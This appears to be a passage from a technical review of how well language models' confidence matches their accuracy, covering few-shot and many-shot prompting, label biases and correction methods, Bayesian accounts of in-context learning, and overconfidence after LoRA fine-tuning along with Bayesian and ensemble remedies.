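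Zhang and colleagues tested models on reasoning questions, using examples that contained explanations. Their main table shows how accuracy and ECE change with the number of examples. Going from one example to eight adds seven explanations, but it also adds seven questions and seven answers, and any of these could change the ECE. Isolating the effect of the explanations would require two prompts with the same questions in the same order, one with explanations and one with only answers. The paper doesn't make this comparison in the main text or the appendix. Its reasoning results therefore show that models can be miscalibrated when they reason from a few examples, but not that the reasoning caused the miscalibration.

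Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared prompting and tuning more systematically in *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*. They adapted Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned Google model, to new tasks using in-context examples, fine-tuning and combinations of the two. They focused on cases with little labelled data, where people are most likely to rely on a few examples, and found miscalibration with every method.

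This suggests that switching from prompting to fine-tuning, or back, may not solve the problem. It is weaker evidence of what examples do by themselves, because Flan-T5 had already been instruction-tuned. If a model was already overconfident, its overconfidence with four examples doesn't show that the examples contributed to it.

Some of the paper's numbers are also hard to interpret. For SST-2 it gives an accuracy of 94.67% next to an ECE of 0.907. If the confidence is the larger of two probabilities that add up to 1, it can never be below 0.5. The worst possible case would then be a confidence of 0.5 on every right answer and 1 on every wrong one:

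$$0.9467 \times 0.5 + 0.0533 \times 1 = 0.527$$

An ECE of 0.907 is therefore impossible under that definition. It would be possible if the confidence were the label's raw probability among all tokens in the vocabulary and averaged about 0.04, but the figure would then mostly measure how rarely the model starts its reply with one of the two labels. The number could also be a misprint or a percentage, and an ECE of 0.907% would mean nearly perfect calibration. Because these readings have opposite implications, the SST-2 figures can't count as evidence in either direction. Li and colleagues' general finding covers several methods and doesn't depend on this one task, but it is safer to treat it as qualitative.

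### Dozens or hundreds of examples

Eight examples were a reasonable maximum for models that could process only a few pages of text, but later models accept prompts with hundreds of labelled examples. In *Uncertainty Unveiled*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested how these longer prompts affect a model's uncertainty. They gave three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.2 and Qwen1.5 7B) between 4 and 128 examples on three easier tasks: AGNews, SST-2 and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. On three harder tasks, logic puzzles about the order of three, five or seven objects, they gave the models between 4 and 240 examples.

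Wang and colleagues measured uncertainty as entropy, which is 0 when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally probable. For each question, they averaged the probabilities over six prompts, each with its own random set of examples. Across models and tasks, entropy generally fell and accuracy rose as they added examples. The table shows how many questions had lower or higher entropy for Llama 3.1 8B than with a four-example prompt. For the remaining questions, entropy changed too little to count.

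| Task | Examples | Less uncertain | More uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 128 | 90.8% | 8.7% |
| SST-2 | 128 | 92.1% | 5.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 128 | 81.2% | 16.6% |
| Ordering three objects | 80 | 40.4% | 46.8% |
| Ordering three objects | 240 | 62.3% | 34.5% |
| Ordering seven objects | 240 | 83.3% | 15.3% |

On the easier tasks, most of the change came early. With 16 examples, the model was already less uncertain on 83.6% of the AGNews questions. On the puzzles with three objects, however, the model's uncertainty with 80 examples had risen on more questions than it had fallen on. Accuracy gained 2.0 percentage points from the questions where uncertainty fell and lost 10.8 points from those where it rose. The gains clearly exceeded the losses only with 240 examples, at 15.9 points against 5.9. Testing only 20, 40 and 80 examples on this task would have suggested that more examples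 made the model worse.

Wang and colleagues observed higher accuracy and lower entropy, but these do not establish that calibration improved. Entropy measures how concentrated the probabilities are, regardless of which answer is right. Suppose a model answers two-way questions with a confidence and accuracy of 0.70 when it has four examples. With 128 examples, its confidence rises to 0.95 and its entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.20 nats. If its accuracy also rises to 0.95, it is still perfectly calibrated, but if its accuracy rises only to 0.85, its ECE increases from 0 to 0.10. Their advice to use a relatively large number of examples is well supported for accuracy, but showing that it also makes the model more reliable requires comparing confidence with accuracy.

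For Llama 3.1 8B, uncertainty predicted which answers were right with a high AUROC that changed little as the prompts grew. Ranking answers by uncertainty therefore remained useful with long prompts, even if the confidences themselves may have become too high.

Averaging over six prompts also makes the entropy different from what a user with a single prompt would see. The entropy of the averaged probabilities has two parts:

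$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{l=1}^{6} H(p_l) \;+\; \Bigl[\,H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{l=1}^{6} H(p_l)\Bigr]$$

Here $p_l$ is the distribution over answers with the $l$-th set of examples, and $\bar{p}$ is the average of the six. The first part is the average uncertainty within a prompt. The second, in brackets, grows when different sets of examples lead to different probabilities. Suppose there are two prompts, and an answer has probability 0.9 under one and 0.5 under the other. The average is 0.7, which has an entropy of 0.611 nats. The average entropy within the prompts is 0.509 nats, and the disagreement between them accounts for the other 0.102.

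Most of the reduction that Wang and colleagues found was in the first part, which they call epistemic uncertainty. So the individual prompts did produce more confident answers, and the fall in total entropy did not come only from different example sets agreeing more. On the harder tasks, the disagreement sometimes grew and offset some of the reduction, as it did for Llama 3.1 8B on the seven-object puzzles. In a further test on harder tasks with two larger, instruction-tuned models, the disagreement rose after the prompt passed 80 examples for Qwen2.5 14B but kept falling for Qwen2.5 32B.

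Repeated examples gave a clearer result here than in the earlier study. On AGNews and the puzzles with five objects, distinct examples reduced Llama 3.1 8B's uncertainty within a prompt, but repeating the same 4 or 10 examples many times did not have the same effect. This suggests that once a few examples establish the format, further confidence comes mostly from new information about the task. That makes it more plausible that confidence and accuracy rise together in long prompts, but it does not show that they rise by the same amount.

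Wang and colleagues' explanation in terms of logits is less convincing. They argue that more examples raise the logit of the correct option and widen its lead over the others. But a higher logit has no effect on the probabilities if the other logits rise equally. For Llama 3.1 8B on CommonsenseQA, the largest logit rose from 24.98 to 28.01 between 4 and 128 examples, while the average difference between the options shrank from 2.86 to 2.53. For Qwen1.5 7B, the difference grew from 3.51 to 3.76. On the puzzles with three objects, it grew for all three models, from 0.51 to 0.77 for Llama. A wider lead may therefore explain the falling entropy on some tasks, but the averages for Llama on CommonsenseQA are evidence against that explanation there.

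Adding examples also weakens some of the biases that their choice and order introduce. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that one order effect faded as the number of examples rose from 3 to 20, on a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

LLaMA 30B is more than three years old, and most people use instruction-tuned models. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) measured the accuracy and ECE of four newer instruction-tuned models on classification tasks before applying any correction. Accuracy usually improved with more examples, while ECE changed erratically on individual tasks, with no regular rise and fall, and fell only slightly on average. Across Phi-4-mini, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5 9B, the average ECE was 0.190 for prompts with 3 to 10 examples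 and 0.181 for prompts with 5 to 15. On a task in which the model decides whether to call a tool, ECE rose with more examples even though accuracy was stable.

ECE varied much more between models than with the number of examples. On the four tasks given to all four models, with randomly chosen examples, the average ECE was 0.079 for Qwen3.5 9B, 0.122 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.223 for Gemma 4 E4B and 0.238 for Phi-4-mini. ECE also varied by task. Qwen3.5 9B had an ECE of 0.049 when identifying counterfactual statements in product reviews and 0.163 when screening prompts for harmful content.

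The choice of examples can also matter more than their number. When Dhar and colleagues replaced random examples with the ones most similar to the question, the average ECE over eight tasks fell from 0.257 to 0.183 for Phi-4-mini and from 0.102 to 0.083 for Qwen3.5 9B, although Qwen3.5 9B's ECE on the screening task rose slightly, to 0.184. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 0.122 to 0.102 on its four tasks. It is the only closed model in the comparison. Dhar and colleagues say they did not include more because of the cost of such tests and because closed models' interfaces return few logprobs.

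## Why a few examples distort the probabilities

Reversing the order of two examples in a prompt adds no information about the task, but it can change many of a model's answers. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) showed this with a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 base model, which classified film reviews after being shown one negative and one positive example. Its accuracy was 88.5% with the negative example first and 51.3%, close to chance, with the positive example first.

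### Three biases towards particular labels

Zhao and colleagues traced this instability to three biases. Majority label bias raises the probability of the label that is most frequent in the examples. Recency bias does the same for the labels nearest the end of the prompt, and common token bias does so for label words that are frequent in pretraining text.

With a single example, one label always has a majority, so one example can be worse than none. On DBPedia, a test with 14 topics, GPT-3 2.7B's average accuracy fell from 36.0% without examples to 25.9% with one, because the model often repeated the example's topic. Recency bias can be stronger than this majority bias. After three positive reviews and one negative one, in that order, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. Common token bias is present even without examples. On DBPedia, the model chose "book" 11 times as often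 as "artist", although the two topics were equally common.

None of these influences depends on the review the model has to classify. Suppose the review alone would give "Positive" a probability of 0.39, or odds of 9 to 14. If the examples multiply those odds by 7/3, the odds become 3 to 2 and the probability 0.60, so the answer changes even though the evidence about the review is the same. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) supports this description with tests on 12 tasks and 12 models. It concludes that examples mainly distort how common the model expects each label to be, and do much less damage to what the model associates with each label.

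A shift like this can greatly reduce accuracy without making the probabilities any worse at separating the classes. With one of Zhao and colleagues' prompts, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a high probability for many negative reviews, but a higher one for positive reviews. Answering "Positive" only when its probability was at least 0.68, instead of 0.5, would have given an accuracy of 94%.

The biases differ between models. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) found a weaker majority effect in the larger and instruction-tuned versions of the open Salamandra models. For Qwen2.5 models, *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* found a shift away from the latest labels, the opposite of recency bias. Examples can also make a well-known assistant's answers more one-sided. In *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student--AI Dialogues* (2026), GPT-4o sorted students into "sensing"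 and "intuitive" learners. With labelled examples, it recognised 112 of the 114 sensing learners and none of the 39 intuitive ones. The study examined only the labels GPT-4o chose, not the probabilities behind them.

### Correcting with a content-free input

Zhao and colleagues' correction, contextual calibration, estimates the bias by keeping the examples but replacing the new review with a content-free input such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label the same probability, but with one prompt containing a negative and a positive example, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%.

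The next step is to divide each label's probability for a real review by its probability for "N/A", then rescale the results to sum to 1:

$$p_{\text{corrected}}(y) = \frac{p(y)\,/\,p_{\text{N/A}}(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\,/\,p_{\text{N/A}}(y')}$$

Suppose a model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.7 and "Negative" 0.3 when the input is "N/A" instead of a review, and gives them 0.6 and 0.4 for a real review. Dividing the review's probabilities by the "N/A" baseline gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.857 and 0.4/0.3 = 1.333. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.39 and 0.61, so the answer changes from "Positive" to "Negative". The review made "Positive" less probable than it was with no review, which is evidence that the review is negative.

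Zhao and colleagues averaged the baseline over "N/A", an empty string and a placeholder for a masked word. On SST-2 with one example, this raised accuracy from 66.5% to 79.0%, compared with 74.2% for "N/A" alone. On AGNews with four examples, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy rose from 61.0% to 85.9%.

### Batch and surprise calibration

An input such as "N/A" can carry meaning in some tasks. If the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question, and both are "N/A", the match may make the model more likely to answer yes. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) found in *Batch Calibration* that contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S on such a task from 81.2% to 56.9%.

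An alternative, batch calibration, estimates the bias from real inputs that need no labels. It averages each label's score over a batch of inputs and subtracts that average from the label's score for each input. For example, suppose four reviews have log-odds for "Positive" (the logarithm of its odds against "Negative") of 2.0, 1.5, 0.6 and 0.3. The uncorrected model labels all four positive because their log-odds are above zero. Subtracting their average, 1.1, puts the last two below zero, so batch calibration labels those two negative. Across 13 tasks with one-shot prompts, PaLM 2-S had an average accuracy of 66.2% without correction, 62.4% with contextual calibration and 74.4% with batch calibration. About ten unlabelled inputs were enough for a good estimate.

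*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that both methods only move the threshold that the log-odds must exceed for a positive answer. In the "N/A" example, the threshold is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 and the review's log-odds are ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so the answer is negative. Batch calibration uses the batch average as its threshold.

A single batch average works less well when each question comes with its own examples, because each prompt then has its own bias. Surprise calibration estimates that bias from the examples in the prompt. Just before each example's label, the model assigns a probability to every possible label. The surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the label that follows, so a label with probability 0.9 has a surprise of 0.11 and one with probability 0.1 has a surprise of 2.30. In tests on four datasets,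 more surprising examples shifted the model further towards their labels.

The method passes the label probabilities at each example, with signs marking which label was correct, to a small neural network. The network outputs an adjustment to each label's log-probability for the new question. Training the network requires labelled data, but the correction then needs no extra runs of the language model per question. Across eight datasets with three examples per prompt, the method raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B from 77.4% to 81.0%, compared with 78.8% for batch calibration.

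### Higher accuracy without better calibration

These papers use "calibration" to mean removing a bias. Zhao and colleagues state that this differs from matching confidence to accuracy, and their results, like the main results for batch and surprise calibration, are about the quality of the chosen labels.

A correction can make every answer right and still leave the model poorly calibrated. Suppose a model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.9 for every positive review and 0.6 for every negative one, with equal numbers of each. It labels every review positive, so its accuracy is 50% and its ECE is 0.35. Dividing by a baseline of 0.75 and 0.25, then normalizing, changes the probabilities of "Positive" to 0.75 and 0.33. Accuracy rises to 100%, but the ECE is still 0.29 because the model is now underconfident. Dividing by the baseline has no effect on a model that is equally overconfident about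 both labels, because its baseline is already even. In practice, one such correction has raised the ECE, as a later section describes.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that contextual calibration also assumes each label should be equally probable when the input has no content. If 70% of reviews are positive, a baseline of 0.7 may be correct, and contextual calibration would then change a calibrated probability of 0.6 to a miscalibrated 0.39. Batch calibration has the same problem when one label is truly more common in the batch. If all four reviews in the earlier example were positive, it would introduce two errors.

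The exact formula for the correction also affects confidence. Zhao and colleagues apply a softmax to the divided probabilities. They needed only the top label, which the softmax never changes, but it does change the confidence. With a baseline of 0.7 and 0.3, a prediction of 0.99 becomes 0.98 after simply rescaling the divided probabilities to sum to 1, and 0.80 after the softmax. There is more reason to expect usable confidences from surprise calibration, because its network trains on the log loss, but higher accuracy alone does not establish that it produces them.

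### Recognising a task and learning it

A competing account holds that examples mainly help the model identify the task, and that individual labels matter less. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the labels in the examples with random ones and found that accuracy barely fell across 12 models. The paper concluded that the examples mostly convey the possible labels, the kind of input and the format.

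Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated this task recognition from task learning, in which the model picks up a new link between inputs and labels. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT (Meta's open model family) on 16 datasets. They used random labels to isolate recognition. For learning, they replaced meaningful labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols and removed the task description, so that the model had to work out the link from the examples.

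With random labels, even small models given eight examples scored above chance, but accuracy stayed roughly flat as model size or the number of examples increased. With arbitrary labels, accuracy rose with both. The largest GPT-3 model and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model needed only 16 arbitrarily labeled examples to match their own accuracy with ordinary labels. Even small models can therefore recognize a task from a few examples, but learning one takes more examples and a larger model.

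If recognizing a task also makes a model confident, its confidence should rise at once and its skill more slowly, leaving it overconfident after the first few examples. The evidence for this overconfidence is mixed. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, LLaMA 30B's average confidence jumped with the first example but was still below its accuracy, at 0.82 versus 0.83 on AGNews and 0.57 versus 0.70 on CB. When a task is familiar, recognizing it can raise accuracy as quickly as confidence.

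Part of the jump also came from the format. Without examples, the average confidence on AGNews was 0.21. The largest of four probabilities that sum to 1 is at least 0.25, so the model must have assigned some probability to tokens other than the four labels.

### In-context learning as Bayesian updating

Task recognition has a natural mathematical form. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that a model infers a hidden concept shared by the examples, such as the task. Its prediction is then an average over possible tasks $z$, weighted by how probable each one is given the examples $D$:

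$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_z p(y \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid D)$$

Suppose a language model starts with a probability of 0.1 that the task is sentiment classification, and each example is nine times as probable under that task as under the alternatives. The probability rises to 0.5 after one example, 0.9 after two and 0.988 after three, so further examples can hardly make the model more certain of the task. If it judges sentiment with 95% confidence but only 85% accuracy, examples that only confirm the task do not close that gap. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) describes in-context learning with this kind of Bayesian updating, in which all the probability eventually goes to the task that best predicts the examples, even if that task is a poor match for the real one.

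In this view, some majority label bias is reasonable. If nothing is known about how common each label is, and three of four randomly chosen examples are positive, the standard Bayesian estimate of the probability that the next one is positive is (3+1)/(4+2) = 0.67. This estimate is too high for SST-2 because the test set is balanced. The same reasoning does not justify recency bias, because when the examples are independent draws from the same source, their order carries no information and cannot affect a Bayesian prediction.

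### Testing the Bayesian account

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested a related requirement, the martingale property. A model's predictions should not change on average when it adds data it has generated itself, because that data is not new evidence. After three heads in four coin flips, the Bayesian estimate for heads is 0.667. If the model generates a fifth flip, the estimate becomes 5/7 = 0.714 after heads and 4/7 = 0.571 after tails. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to 0.667 again.

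Falck and colleagues tested six models, including Llama 2 7B and GPT-4, on simulated data. After 50 real coin flips, most models behaved like a Bayesian reference over the next 25 generated flips, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more frequent over 100 generated flips. On data from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property in the main test. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident about the coin's bias when it had seen few flips, the result most relevant to short prompts.

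The longer runs are weaker evidence because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of departing from Bayesian behaviour at each flip has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 flips. Falck and colleagues acknowledge this and keep their runs fairly short to limit it. They also acknowledge that their simulated data differ from ordinary language tasks.

Later studies suggest that models are Bayesian, but imperfectly so. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, attribute most deviations from Bayesian behaviour to poor priors, which the models then update in a broadly correct way. This would make predictions worst with few examples, before the data outweigh the priors.

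Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that sensitivity to order rules out exact Bayesian prediction, and measure how much higher a model's log loss is than a Bayesian predictor's. After 256 binary symbols, Qwen2.5 7B's predictions, with a small allowance for unexpected symbols, had a log loss only 0.020 bits per symbol higher than the Bayesian ones. On a harder task, continuing pairs of numbers that follow a noisy line, the difference was 0.388 bits with 25 pairs and 0.131 bits with 100.

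Chlon and colleagues prove that averaging predictions over different orders of the same examples never gives a higher expected log loss than picking one order at random. If the right answer has probability 0.8 under one order and 0.4 under another, picking an order at random gives an expected loss of 0.570 nats, while using the average probability of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.511 nats.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the prompt. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but do not prove it, and the prompts contained the model's own answers rather than solved examples. Still, the distortion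 was again greatest when the prompt contained only a few items.

### Which observations each account explains

Task recognition explains why random labels do little harm and why the first example changes confidence so much. The Bayesian account also explains both, since inputs and format are evidence about the task too, and it explains why initial biases fade with more examples. Of these three accounts, only label biases explain why reversing the order of two examples can reduce accuracy to near chance. They also explain why a single example can lower accuracy and why moving a threshold can restore it.

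Label bias may also explain the underconfidence of LLaMA 30B on SST-2 with one example. Suppose a model is 93% confident and 93% accurate on both labels, and an example multiplies the odds of "Positive" by 4. Confidence rises to 98% for reviews predicted positive and falls to 77% for those predicted negative. No answer changes, so accuracy is still 93%, but average confidence drops to 87.5% and the ECE rises from 0 to 0.11. Dividing the label probabilities by a baseline of 0.8 and 0.2 would restore the original confidences exactly, because the bias is the only error in this case.

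## Fine-tuning on a small labelled dataset

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a few hundred or a few thousand labelled examples often leaves a model badly overconfident. SFT uses the same log loss as pretraining. This loss rewards calibrated probabilities, but only on the training examples. After several passes through a small dataset, the model may get all of those examples right. A confidence of 1 is then calibrated on the training examples but too high on new examples, some of which the model gets wrong.

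### Why the loss keeps falling after the last training error

The log loss on an example with the correct answer $y$ depends on the margins by which the logit of $y$ exceeds the other logits:

$$\ell = \ln\Bigl(1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{-(z_y - z_k)}\Bigr)$$

If the model answers correctly, the correct answer's logit is higher than every other logit. Multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 then widens these gaps and lowers the loss. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proves that, once a classifier gets every training example right, this multiplication lowers the loss on the whole training set. It is equivalent to lowering the temperature, so it doesn't change which answer is most probable.

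Suppose a model answers all training questions and 75% of test questions correctly, where each question has two choices and the margin between their logits is always $m$. Its training loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. The loss is $m$ nats higher on a wrong answer than on a right one, so the test loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m}) + 0.25m$.

| Margin | Confidence | Training loss | Test loss | ECE on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
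| 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.287 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 1.50 | 0.25 |

The test loss is lowest at the calibrated margin of 1.1, but training keeps widening the margin because this still lowers the training loss. As the margin grows, the ECE levels off at the error rate of 0.25, but the test loss eventually rises by about 0.25 nats per unit of margin.

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) observed this growth in small networks that learned modular arithmetic. After the networks reached 100% training accuracy, their weight updates aligned with the direction that only scales the logits. The cosine similarity reached 0.9 in the output layers, where 1 means the same direction. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, counteracts this growth. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020), an image classifier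 had classified its whole training set correctly by epoch 300 (an epoch is one pass through the data), but training examples were still moving into the highest confidence bin at epoch 350. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes an example from Guo and colleagues in which an image classifier's test loss rose late in training while its test error changed by only a point or two.

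Even a small model that makes errors on its training data can be overconfident. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) shows overconfidence at every confidence level in a logistic regression with 2,000 simulated examples and 100 input features. Any model that fits a limited sample also fits some of its chance patterns. Training repeatedly on the same examples makes this worse. On the first pass, each example is new to the model, so a confident mistake raises the training loss, but by the tenth pass the model may have memorised the answer and no longer make the mistake.

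### Overconfidence after low-rank adaptation

Most studies of small-data fine-tuning use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs much less memory than training the whole model. LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that a layer with input $x$ computes $W_0x + BAx$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 8, $B$ and $A$ contain 65,536 trainable weights, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$. An adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model still has several million weights, more than enough to fit a few thousand answers.

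Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on six datasets, each with fewer than 10,000 training examples, and measured its confidence from the probabilities of the answer tokens. After 5,000 steps, the ECE was 0.312 on WinoGrande-small (choosing which of two words a sentence needs), 0.310 on ARC-Challenge (hard school science questions), 0.161 on OpenBookQA (elementary science) and 0.040 on BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage).

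On WinoGrande-small, accuracy was only 67.4%, but the ECE was 96% of the error rate. A model that is always certain has an ECE equal to its error rate. The test loss was 3.15 nats, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives both options a probability of 0.5.

Each step used four examples, so 5,000 steps made about 18 passes through the 1,119 training questions of ARC-Challenge, 9 through the 2,249 of ARC-Easy and 4 through the 4,957 of OpenBookQA. The ECE was 92%, 88% and 76% of the error rate on these three datasets, respectively. This ratio was higher on datasets with more passes, which fits the logit-growth argument, although the questions also differ in difficulty.

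Stopping early helped only on some datasets. When Yang and colleagues held out a fifth of the training data and kept the checkpoint that was most accurate on that fifth, the ECE was 0.098 on OpenBookQA but still 0.308 on WinoGrande-small. Accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop, because larger logits alone do not change it.

### A Laplace approximation over the adapter weights

Fine-tuning produces a single set of weights, although many other sets would fit a small dataset about equally well. Bayesian methods average the predictions of many plausible sets. Laplace-LoRA, proposed by Yang and colleagues, approximates this average after ordinary training.

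The method treats the adapter weights as draws from a Gaussian distribution centred on their trained values, with a spread set by the curvature of the loss. If a small change in a weight raises the loss steeply, the data determine that weight well and its spread is narrow. If the loss hardly changes, the spread is wide, up to a limit set by a prior. The full covariance matrix for 6 million weights would have 36 trillion entries, so the method handles each layer separately and compresses the result. It then approximates the logits as a linear function of the weights, which makes the logits Gaussian too. Finally, it draws samples of the logits and averages the resulting probabilities.

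Suppose three equally plausible sets of weights give margins of −2, 6 and 14 on a two-way question. The average margin is 6, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.998, but the three margins give probabilities of 0.12, 0.998 and 1.00, which average 0.71. If all three sets gave a margin of 6, the confidence would stay at 0.998. The method can therefore reduce confidence more on some questions than on others, depending on how uncertain the relevant weights are.

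At 5,000 steps, Laplace-LoRA lowered the ECE on WinoGrande-small from 0.312 to 0.021, with almost no change in accuracy. The width of its prior can be set from the training data alone, which is useful when there are too few labelled examples to hold any out. With held-out data, temperature scaling did nearly as well and is much simpler. Its average ECE over the six datasets was 0.064, compared with 0.048 for Laplace-LoRA and 0.180 for plain LoRA.

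Training with Laplace-LoRA took 1 to 5% more memory and 2 to 14% more time than training with plain LoRA. Yang and colleagues computed the curvature ten times in those runs, though once would be enough. Prediction adds even more overhead, and *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that it takes 4.4 times as much compute as with plain LoRA.

The method is also sensitive to its set-up. When Rahmati, Jantre and colleagues (2025), in *C-LoRA*, ran it on the same model and datasets, calibration became much worse on three of the six. On ARC-Easy, the ECE was 0.459, compared with 0.135 for plain LoRA. Because accuracy was 85.3%, overconfidence can account for at most 0.147 of that error, and the rest must be underconfidence. A prior that allowed the weights too much spread could explain this.

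### Ensembles of adapters

An ensemble trains several adapters on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples, and averages their probabilities. *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, 2023) used five adapters for LLaMA-13B, each trained for 20 epochs. Ensembling usually improved accuracy and calibration, but the ensembles were still overconfident, especially on the smallest datasets. The last column shows how close they were to being certain of every answer.

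| Dataset | Training examples | Accuracy | ECE | ECE as a share of the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 8,741 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 35% |
| OpenBookQA | 4,957 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 47% |
| ARC-Easy | 2,249 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 64% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 61% |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 411 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 68% |
| MMLU, social sciences | 397 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 70% |

Averaging lowers confidence only where the adapters disagree. If four adapters give an answer a probability of 0.99 and the fifth gives it 0.01, the average is 0.79, but if all five give the same wrong answer 0.99, the average is still 0.99. In tests by Yang and colleagues, ensembles of three adapters lowered the average ECE over the six datasets from 0.198 to 0.152 and raised accuracy by about one point.

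An adapter for LLaMA-13B takes up 30 megabytes, compared with 25 gigabytes for the model, so storage is not a problem. The compute needed for training and prediction grows in proportion to the number of adapters.

Wang and colleagues also tried very strong weight decay (100 to 1,000, instead of the usual 0.01) on the matrix $B$ only. Shrinking $B$ towards zero moves the model back towards its pretrained weights. The strong decay stopped the test loss from growing sharply during training, which ensembling alone did not, but it usually reduced accuracy somewhat. Combining strong decay with ensembling gave the lowest test losses.

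### Learning the uncertainty during training

Newer methods learn a distribution over adapter weights during fine-tuning. BLoB (2024) learns a mean and a variance for every entry of $A$. C-LoRA places a small square matrix $E$ between $B$ and $A$, so the adapter becomes $BEA$, and makes only $E$ random. In each adapted layer, a small neural network takes the input and outputs the mean and variance of the entries of $E$, so the uncertainty can differ from one question to the next. C-LoRA predicts by averaging the probabilities from ten samples of $E$.

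Bayesian-LoRA, the method of Lin and colleagues, learns a distribution over two small matrices for each adapted layer. A learned transformation gives this distribution a more flexible shape than a Gaussian, and other learned matrices expand each sample into full versions of $A$ and $B$. The main tests use 9 by 9 small matrices and average four samples.

The table compares each method with plain LoRA on LLaMA2-7B. In each cell, the figure for plain LoRA comes first, and both figures come from the method's own paper. Accuracies are percentages.

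| Dataset | Laplace-LoRA: ECE | Accuracy | C-LoRA: ECE | Accuracy | Bayesian-LoRA: ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande-small | 0.308 → 0.078 | 67.0 → 66.9 | 0.298 → 0.069 | 69.4 → 66.2 | 0.308 → 0.049 | 68.0 → 70.9 |
| WinoGrande-medium | 0.249 → 0.048 | 73.7 → 73.7 | 0.230 → 0.037 | 74.6 → 70.5 | 0.249 → 0.030 | 73.7 → 74.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.261 → 0.075 | 64.9 → 66.9 | 0.306 → 0.088 | 67.7 → 67.8 | 0.261 → 0.092 | 64.9 → 68.9 |
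| ARC-Easy | 0.089 → 0.034 | 85.2 → 85.4 | 0.135 → 0.043 | 85.2 → 84.4 | 0.089 → 0.053 | 85.2 → 85.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.098 → 0.035 | 77.7 → 78.1 | 0.153 → 0.040 | 81.6 → 78.3 | 0.098 → 0.057 | 77.7 → 81.6 |
| BoolQ | 0.074 → 0.019 | 85.8 → 85.8 | 0.059 → 0.016 | 87.7 → 84.6 | 0.074 → 0.021 | 85.8 → 86.1 |

C-LoRA lost three to four points of accuracy on four of the six datasets. Its average ECE of 0.049 was somewhat better than the 0.060 that Rahmati and colleagues measured for BLoB. They trained C-LoRA for 1,500 steps on most datasets and the other methods for 5,000, so shorter training may account for some of its advantage over plain LoRA. Sampling was largely unnecessary, since using only the mean of $E$, with a temperature fitted on held-out data, gave an average ECE of 0.040.

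The Bayesian-LoRA results have a similar complication, because Lin and colleagues trained it with label smoothing, which replaces the target probability of 1 for the right answer with a slightly lower one. The training loss then has its minimum at a finite margin, so label smoothing limits logit growth even without the Bayesian part. Their ECEs for plain LoRA match those that Yang and colleagues published in 2023, down to the standard deviations. If Yang and colleagues trained their models without label smoothing, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the Bayesian part.

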